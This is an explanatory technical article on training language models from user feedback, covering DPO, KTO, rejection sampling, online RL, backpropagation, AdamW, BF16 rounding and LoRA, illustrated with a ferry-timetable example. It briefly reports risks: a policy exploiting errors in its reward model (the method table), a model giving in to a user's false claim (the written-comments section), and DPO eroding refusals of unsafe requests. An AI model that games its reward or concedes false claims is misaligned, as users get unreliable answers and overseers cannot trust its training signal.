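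Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes a method for correcting a single mistake that the company's coding model makes during a very long task. In Cursor's example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls. The final reward barely reflects the one error, so the training system inserts a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the model's token probabilities change. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to produce the changed probabilities without the hint.

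A similar hint in the ferry case might be "Check which winter each timetable covers". With the hint in its input, the model would probably give "No" a much higher probability, and training would move the model's probability without the hint towards that higher value. A user's written complaint could supply the hint, if somebody had checked that the complaint was right. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but reported no separate result for it in the announcement, so how much the method contributed to the finished model is unknown.

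### Why training leaves out retrieved text

Pages that the system retrieves before the model starts writing are part of the input, and training adjusts only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model searches partway through writing, however, the finished text mixes the model's words with words from web pages. In *Search-R1*, for example, the model writes a query between two markers, the software runs the search and inserts the top three passages, and the model continues writing.

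The training software has to mask the pasted passages, which means leaving their tokens out of the loss. One reason is that the chance of a search engine returning a certain timetable for a query does not depend on the policy's weights, so it contributes nothing to the policy gradient. *R1-Searcher* (2025), a similar project, gives the more practical reason that the model is not supposed to generate these documents. Without masking, a high score for the ferry answer would also train the model to write out the ferry company's timetable from memory, and it may well then invent timetables.

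In *Search-R1*, a model with 7 billion weights gave exactly the right answer to 43.1% of questions with masking and 34.3% without it, averaged over seven sets of test questions. The researchers also left the retrieved tokens out of the KL penalty in GRPO.

The passages still influence training, because the model's own words depend on them. The policy learns which queries lead to good answers and how to use the results. *R-Search* (2025) also has the model write down the relevant evidence from each search. Training covers these notes because the model wrote them, while the original documents stay masked. In the ferry case, the model could get credit for noting the date on a timetable, but not for the text of the timetable.

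### Rejection sampling

A simpler approach is to keep only the best answer and train the model to imitate it. Researchers call this rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues build such a training set from users' conversations before each new release:

1. Take a conversation and choose the most suitable model from a set of candidates.
2. Have that model write several replies.
3. Score the replies with the reward model and find the highest score.
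4. Keep the best reply if its score reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise, skip the conversation.
5. Train the product's model on the replies kept, using supervised fine-tuning.

With a threshold of 0.8, the ferry question would add the linked "No" to the training set, and the other three answers would have no effect. If the best answer had scored 0.5, the question would add nothing. A fixed threshold is a crude filter because reward-model scores are not comparable between questions.

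Training then raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer with the ordinary next-token loss. In policy-gradient terms, the best answer gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0, so the model never learns directly from a bad answer. It may become less likely to write "Yes", but only because "No" has become more likely.

The approach lets engineers use the same software as for supervised fine-tuning, check the chosen answers before training on them, and have a stronger model write them. Meta generated some of its candidate answers with models that had 405 billion weights, although the product ran on one with 70 billion because it was cheaper.

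Rejection sampling also limits the damage from a flawed score, which is why Nie and colleagues used their biased models of user reactions only at this stage, as extra scores for ranking replies. A biased score can rank the wrong reply first among a handful, but the policy isn't trained for thousands of steps to raise that score. Meta followed supervised fine-tuning with a short round of DPO, for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then with reinforcement learning.

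### Fresh questions and fresh answers

The policy gradient assumes that the current policy wrote the answers it is being trained on, an arrangement called on-policy training. Large training systems rarely meet this assumption exactly, because some machines write answers while others update the weights, so that neither group has to wait. By the time a machine finishes a long answer, the weights may have been updated several times. Lambert points out that even with identical weights, the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Engineers correct for these mismatches by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap (2, for example) so that a single token can't dominate the overall update.

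Questions can be out of date too. Meta tested recent conversations against older ones. The policy wrote new replies in both cases, and only the conversations leading up to those replies differed. Using recent conversations raised engagement depth (use among active users) by 10.6%, and the gain in engagement breadth was about as large as the gain from switching from online DPO to GRPO.

Each conversation depends on the model's earlier replies, so old logs may be full of users correcting mistakes that the current model no longer makes. Single questions about ferries should go out of date less than long conversations, but logs from last winter will still contain that season's timetables.

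### Training on users' live reactions

Cursor has gone further by training on the text that users saw. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it. This reaction determines the reward, so no reward model is necessary.

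In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to make no suggestion when p is lower. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

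The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

A search product could use the same arithmetic to decide when the model should say that it found no reliable ferry timetable. Giving a wrong ferry time is worse than suggesting an unwanted line of code, so the team might set the reward to 0.1 for a correct answer, −0.9 for a wrong one, and 0 for saying it doesn't know. Answering would then have a positive expected reward only when the model's chance of being right was above 90%.

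In training on live reactions, users normally see only one answer to each question, so there are no other answers to compare it with. The baseline has to come from elsewhere, such as the average reward across a batch of different questions. An answer's reward can then be above or below the baseline partly because of the question rather than the quality of the answer. This is one reason such training needs a lot of data.

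It also needs frequent releases, because the policy gradient requires reactions to the current model. In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. For Composer, its larger coding model, the cycle took about five hours in 2026, including tests to catch versions that had become worse. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that this training increased the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut response time by 10.3%.

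Programmers accept or reject a Tab suggestion almost at once, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The ferry user, however, may ask on Friday evening and not find out until Sunday morning that there is no boat. By then, a company that updates its model every five hours could have replaced it seven times. If the company waits for the complaint, its training data is no longer on-policy, but if it trains sooner, it may count a wrong answer as a success. The late complaint would be more useful for training the reward model, which can learn from answers by older versions of the language model and then score the current version's answers.

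## Updating the model directly from rated answers

Direct methods train the language model on the rated answers themselves. They compute a loss from the logged text, so a thumbs-down on answer A lowers the probability of A. Reinforcement learning normally uses the rated answers only to train a reward model, which then scores new answers that the language model writes during training. Direct methods need neither the reward model nor the new answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted approach to training on preferences.

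### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO has the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is the highest average reward minus β times the KL from the reference model. This goal has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π*(y) is the best policy's probability for answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the ferry example, the reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.4, the rewards are 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", and β is 0.5. The formula gives "No" a probability of 0.73, the same optimum as before.

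For a real model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a question. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. In the toy example, the difference is 0.5 × [ln(0.73/0.4) − ln(0.27/0.6)], or 0.7, which matches the gap between the rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. The reward gap can be calculated from the two language models' probabilities, so a separate reward model is unnecessary.

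Putting this difference into the usual loss for comparisons gives the DPO loss:

margin = β × (change in the chosen answer's log-probability − change in the rejected answer's)

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−margin)))

Both changes are relative to the reference model. For the ferry pair, the software runs the chosen "No" and the rejected answer A through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens under each model.

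Gradient descent then moves the weights in this direction:

β × k × (∇ln π(chosen) − ∇ln π(rejected)), where k = 1 / (1 + e^margin)

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The factor k makes the update larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and k is 0.5. At a margin of 3, k is 0.05, and at −3 it is 0.95. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's output could degenerate.

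### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. With β = 0.1, two very different outcomes get the same loss:

| Change in chosen answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the first case, the chosen answer becomes 2.7 times as likely. In the second, its probability falls to about a seventh of what it was. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair doesn't determine which ones.

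Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it by training models with DPO on a single question with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely. The fall can also be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" became more likely.

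They attribute this to similarity between the two answers. A toy model with one internal number illustrates the effect. Suppose each word's score is that number multiplied by a fixed weight, which is 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". If the number is 0.5, the probabilities are 36% for "No", 59% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower the number, because "Never" has the larger weight. At −0.5, "No" is more likely than "Never", at 11% against 7%, but "Yes" has risen to 82%. "No" and "Never" are similar in that both have positive weights, so lowering the number reduces both their scores, while it raises the score of "Yes", whose weight is negative.

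For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. They trained models on groups of 512 answer pairs, sorted by how similar the two answers in each pair were. The more similar the two answers were, the further the probability of the chosen answers fell, though in the least similar group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this effect.

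Training with DPO on pairs of similar answers can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama 3 write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, then trained it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the model refused only 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%, although the training was meant to teach it to refuse. A search team could make the same mistake by pairing two correct ferry answers that differ only in tone.

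### Why old answers make it worse

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another cause, the squeezing effect. When training lowers one answer's score, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer gains most. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as it often is when an older model wrote it.

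Suppose the policy can give four answers to the ferry question. The table shows the result of one downward push on either the old logged answer or the policy's own wrong "Yes", with the push the same size in both cases.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down the old logged answer | After pushing down "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", from last winter's timetable | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| "No", from this winter's timetable | 20% | 14% | 28% |
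| "Please check with the ferry company" | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| Old logged answer | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Lowering the probability of an answer that the policy rarely writes makes its most common mistake even more common, while lowering the probability of that mistake makes the correct answer more likely. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which the table leaves out, but Ren and Sutherland found that the downward push often outweighs this. They tracked many kinds of answer while training small models on 5,000 pairs, and nearly all became less likely. The exception was the text produced by picking the most likely token at each step, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. This may explain why some models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

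Fresh pairs avoid this problem but can have the other one, because two answers from the same model tend to be alike. In their DRIFT experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried pairs in which the current model wrote both answers, one with the user's complaint in its input and one without. After two rounds on the full data, the 7-billion-weight model's WildBench score fell by 2.5 points to 46.2, whereas pairs with disliked answers from the log had raised it.

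### Remedies

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. A team with few ratings may not be able to discard the other 95%.

Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answer takes less computation. The added term distinguishes the two cases in the first table because it is larger when the chosen answer has become less likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a term of this kind largely suppressed the decline. Such a term also prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

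Ren and Sutherland suggest fine-tuning the model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. The rejected answer is then no longer unlikely when DPO starts, so lowering its probability does less damage. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

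Other researchers have changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) compares a new loss with DPO on a summarization dataset. Among chosen answers that had become less likely after the first pass through the data, 99.99% became even less likely in the second pass with DPO, compared with 10.91% with the new loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a loss that guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen answer, and reports better results than DPO and two earlier fixes.

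However, a loss that keeps the chosen answer's probability up doesn't necessarily produce a better model. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics using 20 versions of DPO, five times each. None was significantly better than the original, including Cal-DPO and DPOP, which were meant to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling.

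Displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that it matters more in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. The ferry question is one such problem. A team using DPO should therefore track the chosen answers' log-probabilities as well as the loss, and check what the trained model writes in place of those answers.

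### KTO and single thumbs

DPO can't use a lone thumbs-down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a loss for single answers that people have marked as good or bad. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimization after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly than gains.

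Let r be the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model, and z the reference point. The losses are:

liked answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

disliked answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and λ_D and λ_U are the weights that engineers give to liked and disliked answers (D for desirable, U for undesirable). Training reduces the loss by moving liked answers above the reference point and disliked ones below it.

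The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is roughly how far the policy has moved overall. Measuring it properly would require generating new answers, so the software estimates it instead. It pairs each question in a batch with the answer to a different one, such as the ferry question with a risotto recipe, and averages the changes in the answers' log-probabilities. If the average is negative, it uses 0.

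Suppose z is 2 and β is 0.1. A liked answer whose log-probability has risen by 1 has a loss of 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.50 it would have at the reference point, because it has risen by less than the general drift. Raising the probability of every answer therefore isn't enough to reduce the loss, and the model has to learn what distinguishes the liked answers.

KTO also differs from DPO in how it treats examples that the model still fits badly. If a liked answer remains far below the reference point, with β(r − z) at −5, KTO's push is under 3% of its maximum, whereas DPO's push at a margin of −5 is 99% of its maximum. The weaker push protects a KTO-trained model from some careless ratings, but the model may also learn little from a correct rating that contradicts what it has already learned, such as the first complaint after the ferry company cancels its Sunday service.

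### Weighting likes and dislikes

When one kind of rating is much more common, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that:

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of likes) / (λ_U × number of dislikes) ≤ 1.5

With 9,000 likes and 1,000 dislikes, a team would set λ_D to 1 and λ_U between 6 and 9. This range comes from benchmark experiments where producing good answers mattered more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks where bad answers do more harm, possibly including questions about ferry times, the researchers suggest giving dislikes the larger total weight, which here means setting λ_U above 9.

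These weights also determine what share of raters must like an answer for training to make it more likely. With equal weights, the share must be more than half. With λ_U at 9, the threshold is 90%, so an answer that 80% of raters like becomes less likely. That is reasonable if answers to such questions normally get 90% approval. But if answers about cancelled ferries normally get 50%, the same weights would make most of them less likely, including the correct ones. Setting the weights separately for each kind of question would reduce this problem.

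KTO cannot account for what people who didn't rate would have said. It also assumes that all raters judge by the same standard, and with equal weights it favors the majority's judgment. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that this can disadvantage groups underrepresented among raters. The majority can also be wrong about facts. If most ratings of answer A arrive on Friday, before anybody has gone to the pier, KTO will make A more likely.

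DPO has a different weakness, which is that it can favour the minority's choice when raters disagree. Suppose 60% prefer answer B and 40% prefer A. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when training raises B's odds against A by a factor of about 58. If the reference model wrote A 100 times as often as B, the trained model will still write A more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that even DPO's best policy can favour the minority's choice, whereas a KTO update with equal weights moves towards the majority's.

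In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion weights. It still beat DPO on a 7-billion-weight model after they discarded 90% of the liked answers. Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), it did not outperform DPO on two models of similar size, and in Li's tests it was two points ahead at 1.5 billion weights but nearly four behind at 7 billion. All three projects used paired data or split pairs into single examples, so none of them shows how well KTO works with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the small minority of users who give them.

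### Learning from written comments

A comment such as "that timetable is from last year" can be used to train a model without anyone turning it into a number. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's next message much as Cursor uses a hint. They compute the probability of each token in the model's answer with and without the message in the input. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

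Suppose the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.6 in answer A, but gives it 0.1 when the user's complaint is added to the input. The advantage of "Yes" is then ln(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. If the probability of "ferry" goes from 0.95 to 0.94, its advantage is −0.01. Training therefore lowers the probability of "Yes" and barely changes that of "ferry", whereas a single score for the whole answer would affect both words. If the user's next message is about something else, adding it to the input hardly changes the probabilities, so training hardly changes the weights.

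The researchers trained four models on 14,000 public conversations. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, improved on all five tests, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. A smaller model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on mathematics and coding. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less, and its scores on mathematics and coding fell. This method doesn't involve writing new answers, which may be why it did better than Liu and colleagues' training on answers rewritten in response to complaints, although the two groups mostly used different tests.

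The main danger is that the method reinforces the model's response to a comment even when the comment is wrong. If a user wrongly insists that the ferry runs on Sundays and the model tends to give in, training will reinforce that concession. Training can also change the model quickly. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, 50 exchanges were enough for the trained model to beat the original more than 85% of the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate honest feedback from hostile feedback, so a search team would still have to check factual complaints before using them for training.

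Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, put the comment before the question and train the model to produce the answer that received that comment. The model would learn to write answer A after "wrong year's timetable" and answer B after "correct, with a current source". In use, the product adds the desired praise to every question. The researchers then have the model answer questions with such praise added, collect new comments on the answers and train it again. The method can use mixed comments such as "correct but too long" because nobody has to classify them as good or bad. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat rejection sampling and GRPO.

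### Choosing between direct methods and reinforcement learning

Li's study is the most controlled recent comparison, with the same code, data and family of models. At 1.5 billion weights, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 51.2% for KTO and 49.1% for DPO. Supervised fine-tuning, which simply imitates correct solutions, reached 54.4%, more than either direct method. At 7 billion weights, the order of these last three methods reversed, with DPO at 83.9%, KTO at 80.2% and supervised fine-tuning at 76.4%. Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size. On harder mathematics and general knowledge, the methods tested at 1.5 billion weights scored within about half a percentage point of each other.

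These results favour reinforcement learning where a program can check the answer, at least for small models. They are weaker evidence about user ratings, where GRPO would depend on an imperfect reward model. Meta's A/B test also slightly favoured GRPO over online DPO, but both versions trained on fresh answers. DPO can also train without new answers, which makes it a sensible first choice for a team with a few thousand checked pairs. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive once the team has enough ratings to train a good reward model and can keep collecting more.

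| Data available | Method | Freshness | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from a recent model | DPO | Recent answers work best | Low: two language models, no new answers | The chosen answer becomes less likely, especially if the two are alike |
| Pairs from an old or different model | Fine-tuning on both answers, then DPO | Old logs are usable | Low, with one extra stage | The model learns bad answers that DPO then fails to remove |
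| Single thumbs | KTO | Old logs are usable, but may cover mistakes the model no longer makes | Low: like DPO, without the work of building pairs | Unrepresentative raters and popular errors |
| Follow-up messages | Comparing token probabilities with and without the message | Designed for the current model, but also worked on other models' logs | Low: one extra pass through the model | False or hostile complaints |
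| Written comments, including mixed ones | Training on answers with the comment in the input | Starts from logs, then needs new answers and comments | Moderate | The model imitates the style of praised answers without being correct |
| Enough ratings for a reliable reward model | GRPO or another reinforcement learning method | New answers for every batch, and regular new ratings | High: several answers per question, all scored | The policy exploits errors in the reward model |

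## How the training signal reaches individual weights

Reinforcement learning, DPO and KTO all produce a number for each token in an answer. The number's sign determines whether training makes the token more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. The training software then converts these numbers into changes to billions of weights. A model with three possible words is small enough to show the whole calculation.

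### From one token to six weights

Suppose the model is about to write the first word of the ferry answer, and its last layer gives "yes" a score of 2, "no" a score of 1 and "maybe" a score of 0. To turn these scores into probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model writes "yes" and cites the old timetable. The finished answer gets a reward one standard deviation below the average for its question, so every token in it has an advantage of −1.

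The software first calculates a push on each score. For the word that the model wrote, this is the advantage times 1 minus the word's probability. For each of the other words, it is the advantage times minus that word's probability:

- "yes": −1 × (1 − 0.665) = −0.335
- "no": −1 × (−0.245) = +0.245
- "maybe": −1 × (−0.090) = +0.090

"No" gets a bigger upward push than "maybe" only because the model already gave it a higher probability. The calculation includes no information that marks "no" as the right answer.

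Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers that reach the last layer. A real model has thousands of these inputs, but suppose this one has two, 0.5 and −1.0. Each word then has two weights, and each weight changes by:

change = step size × push on the word's score × input

With a step size of 0.1, the first weight for "yes" changes by 0.1 × −0.335 × 0.5, or −0.017. The table shows all six weights, with starting values that give the scores above.

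| Word | Weight on the first input (0.5) | Weight on the second input (−1.0) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 2 → 1.983 | −1 → −0.967 | 0.665 → 0.650 |
| "No" | 1 → 1.012 | −0.5 → −0.524 | 0.245 → 0.257 |
| "Maybe" | 1 → 1.005 | 0.5 → 0.491 | 0.090 → 0.093 |

The second weight for "yes" goes up even though the word becomes less likely. That weight's input is negative, so a larger weight lowers the score for "yes".

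*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in one framework, where they differ mainly in how they push the model's scores. Supervised fine-tuning on an answer that starts with "no" would push the three scores by −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090, making "maybe" less likely too. DPO also scales its pushes so that answer pairs the model ranks wrongly have more effect.

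### Backpropagation through earlier layers

The two inputs to the last layer depend on weights in earlier layers, and training changes those weights too. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates the gradient, works backwards from the scores.

For the first input, the software multiplies each word's push by that word's weight and adds the results: (2 × −0.335) + (1 × 0.245) + (1 × 0.090) = −0.335. The same calculation for the second input gives +0.257. Lowering the first input or raising the second would therefore have made "yes" less likely. The software passes these two numbers to the layer below as errors.

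As in the last layer, the gradient for any weight is the error arriving at its output times the activity at its input. Suppose a weight in the layer below connects a unit with an activity of 0.8 to the first input. Its gradient is −0.335 × 0.8, or −0.268, and a step size of 0.1 lowers it by 0.027. If the unit's activity had been 0, the weight would have stayed the same, because it would have had no effect on this word. Many layers also apply a curved function to their output. The software multiplies the error by the function's slope, so little of the error gets through where the curve is nearly flat.

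Repeating this layer by layer gives the gradient for every weight in one backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. Testing each weight separately would require running the model billions of times.

A language model uses the same weights at every position in the text, so a weight's gradient is a sum over many positions, including positions in the question and the retrieved pages. Masking keeps the words of a retrieved timetable out of the loss, but the model uses numbers computed from those words when it writes an answer such as "yes", and the error flows back through those numbers. Training can therefore change how the model processes a date on a page, as well as what it writes afterwards.

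### From a gradient to a step

Real training averages the gradient over a batch before changing any weights. The ferry token gives the first weight for "yes" a gradient of −0.335 × 0.5, or −0.167. If the answer has 30 tokens and the batch has 512 answers, the batch size Meta used in its work on love reactions, averaging reduces that contribution to about −0.00001. The weight can still go up if the other answers' contributions raise it.

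Engineers then usually limit the size of the gradient, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the toy example this size is 0.47. With a limit of 0.25, the software would multiply all six entries by 0.53, which shortens the step without changing its direction. This is called gradient clipping, and it limits the effect of an unusual batch on the model. It is separate from the clipping in PPO.

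Most developers also use an optimiser called Adam, or its variant AdamW, to set the size of each weight's step. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × gradient²

It then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v, in the direction that lowers the loss. Dividing by √v makes the step depend on how consistent the gradient is, not how large. Weights with steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.0001 both move by about one learning rate per step. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

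Because m is a running average, a batch also affects later steps. A tenth of its gradient enters m at once, and that contribution shrinks by 10% at each later step. The ferry rating can therefore still change weights several steps after its batch.

Reinforcement learning may not need AdamW's adjustments to plain gradient descent. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared the two methods. On Qwen3-8B, plain gradient descent averaged 70.0 across six tests and AdamW averaged 69.5. This may be because the running average of past gradients predicted the next gradient poorly. Their similarity was −0.007 in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. However, a program checked the answers in these experiments. User ratings are noisier, so averaging over several batches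 may help more.

*AuroraRL* (2026) puts the learning rate at around one millionth for this kind of training, compared with one ten-thousandth for pre-training. When steps are this small, the way a computer stores numbers begins to matter.

### Changes too small to store

Models often run on BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that rounding erases a change to a weight if the change is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step is 26 times too small.

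The training software preserves the change by also keeping a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master copy. Each step updates the master copy, and the software then rounds it to produce the 16-bit weights the model uses to generate its next answers. After about 26 steps in the same direction, the 16-bit weight moves to its next possible value. If later batches push the master weight back before then, the 16-bit weight doesn't change.

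In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both copies of the weights while training a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. In an average step, more than 99% of the master weights changed, but only about 0.6% of the 16-bit weights did. With a coarser 8-bit format, the share fell to 0.07%. A batch containing the ferry answer could therefore change nearly every master weight and still leave unchanged more than 99% of the 16-bit weights, which the model uses to write the next answer.

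Larger steps would get past the rounding, but in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

### Training a small adapter

Engineers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It relies on a pattern that is visible in the toy example, where all six changes came from just five numbers, the three pushes and the two inputs. LoRA stores its changes in the same compact form:

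new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

W is a block of original weights, B and A are two much smaller blocks, and α is a fixed scaling number. The rank r is the number of pairs of lists that LoRA multiplies together, so the toy update has a rank of 1. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Backpropagation works as usual, but the software updates only A and B.

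In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines reported experiments in which even rank-1 adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The best learning rate for adapters was about ten times that for full training, and adapters worked much better when they covered more than the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. For training on human feedback, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which PPO with LoRA matched or slightly beat full training on a 7-billion-weight model.

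Thinking Machines attributes the result to how little information a reward contains. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from every token of an example, while a right-or-wrong verdict on a whole answer supplies about one bit. One of the mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, for a total of about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model had 3 million weights, more than enough to store that information.

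By the same reasoning, a thumbs rating supplies at most one bit of information. If 90% of ratings are thumbs-up, each rating supplies less than half a bit on average, because most ratings are easy to predict.

### How many weights change over a whole run

Rounding also complicates a well-known finding about reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared public models before and after training and reported that only about 5 to 30% of the weights had changed. Their sample included DPO and KTO, two methods designed for human preferences. DPO changed 19% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model and 5% in a 70-billion-weight one, and KTO changed 4% and 19% in two smaller models. Supervised fine-tuning, by comparison, changed at least 85%.

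The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers. The researchers then repeated DPO training but updated only those weights. The average test score was 41.9, compared with 40.3 for full training, so the other weights evidently didn't need to change.

Mukherjee and colleagues thought the main cause was training on answers close to those the model already writes, which need only small adjustments. Fine-tuning a model on its own best answers changed only 9% of its weights, while DPO on unfamiliar answers changed about 93%. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping made little difference.

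Later work showed that how many weights change depends heavily on rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit numbers. The models performed just as well, but no weights stayed unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, objected that the original study ignored differences of up to 0.00001. That is a large change for a very small weight, and a large BF16 weight cannot change by so little. Using a method suited to BF16, they found that between 8% and 64% of weights had changed in a newer set of models. A higher learning rate made most of the remaining weights change too.

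In their 2026 work on Adam, Mukherjee and colleagues also attribute the unchanged weights to very small updates combined with rounding. They found that plain gradient descent changed between 0.02% and 0.46% of weights, far fewer than AdamW did, probably because Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise remove.

| What researchers compared | Share of weights that changed |
|---|---|
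| Before and after a whole run, ignoring differences up to 0.00001 (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) | 4–32% |
| Before and after a whole run, with a count suited to BF16 (Zhu and colleagues) | 8–64% |
| Before and after a whole run with plain gradient descent (Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) | 0.02–0.46% |
| One step, 16-bit weights (Hu and colleagues) | about 0.6% |
| One step, 32-bit master weights (Hu and colleagues) | more than 99% |

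These figures are consistent with one another. Nearly every weight receives a training signal, but the signal doesn't always add up to a change large enough to store. The 2025 result therefore can't mean that most of the model receives no signal.

Rounding can't explain everything, though, because the visible changes tend to fall in the same places. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In a typical block, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. This extra overlap disappeared when the researchers rewrote parts of the model in a mathematically equivalent form with different weights. The starting weights therefore seem to influence where changes appear, whatever the training data are about.

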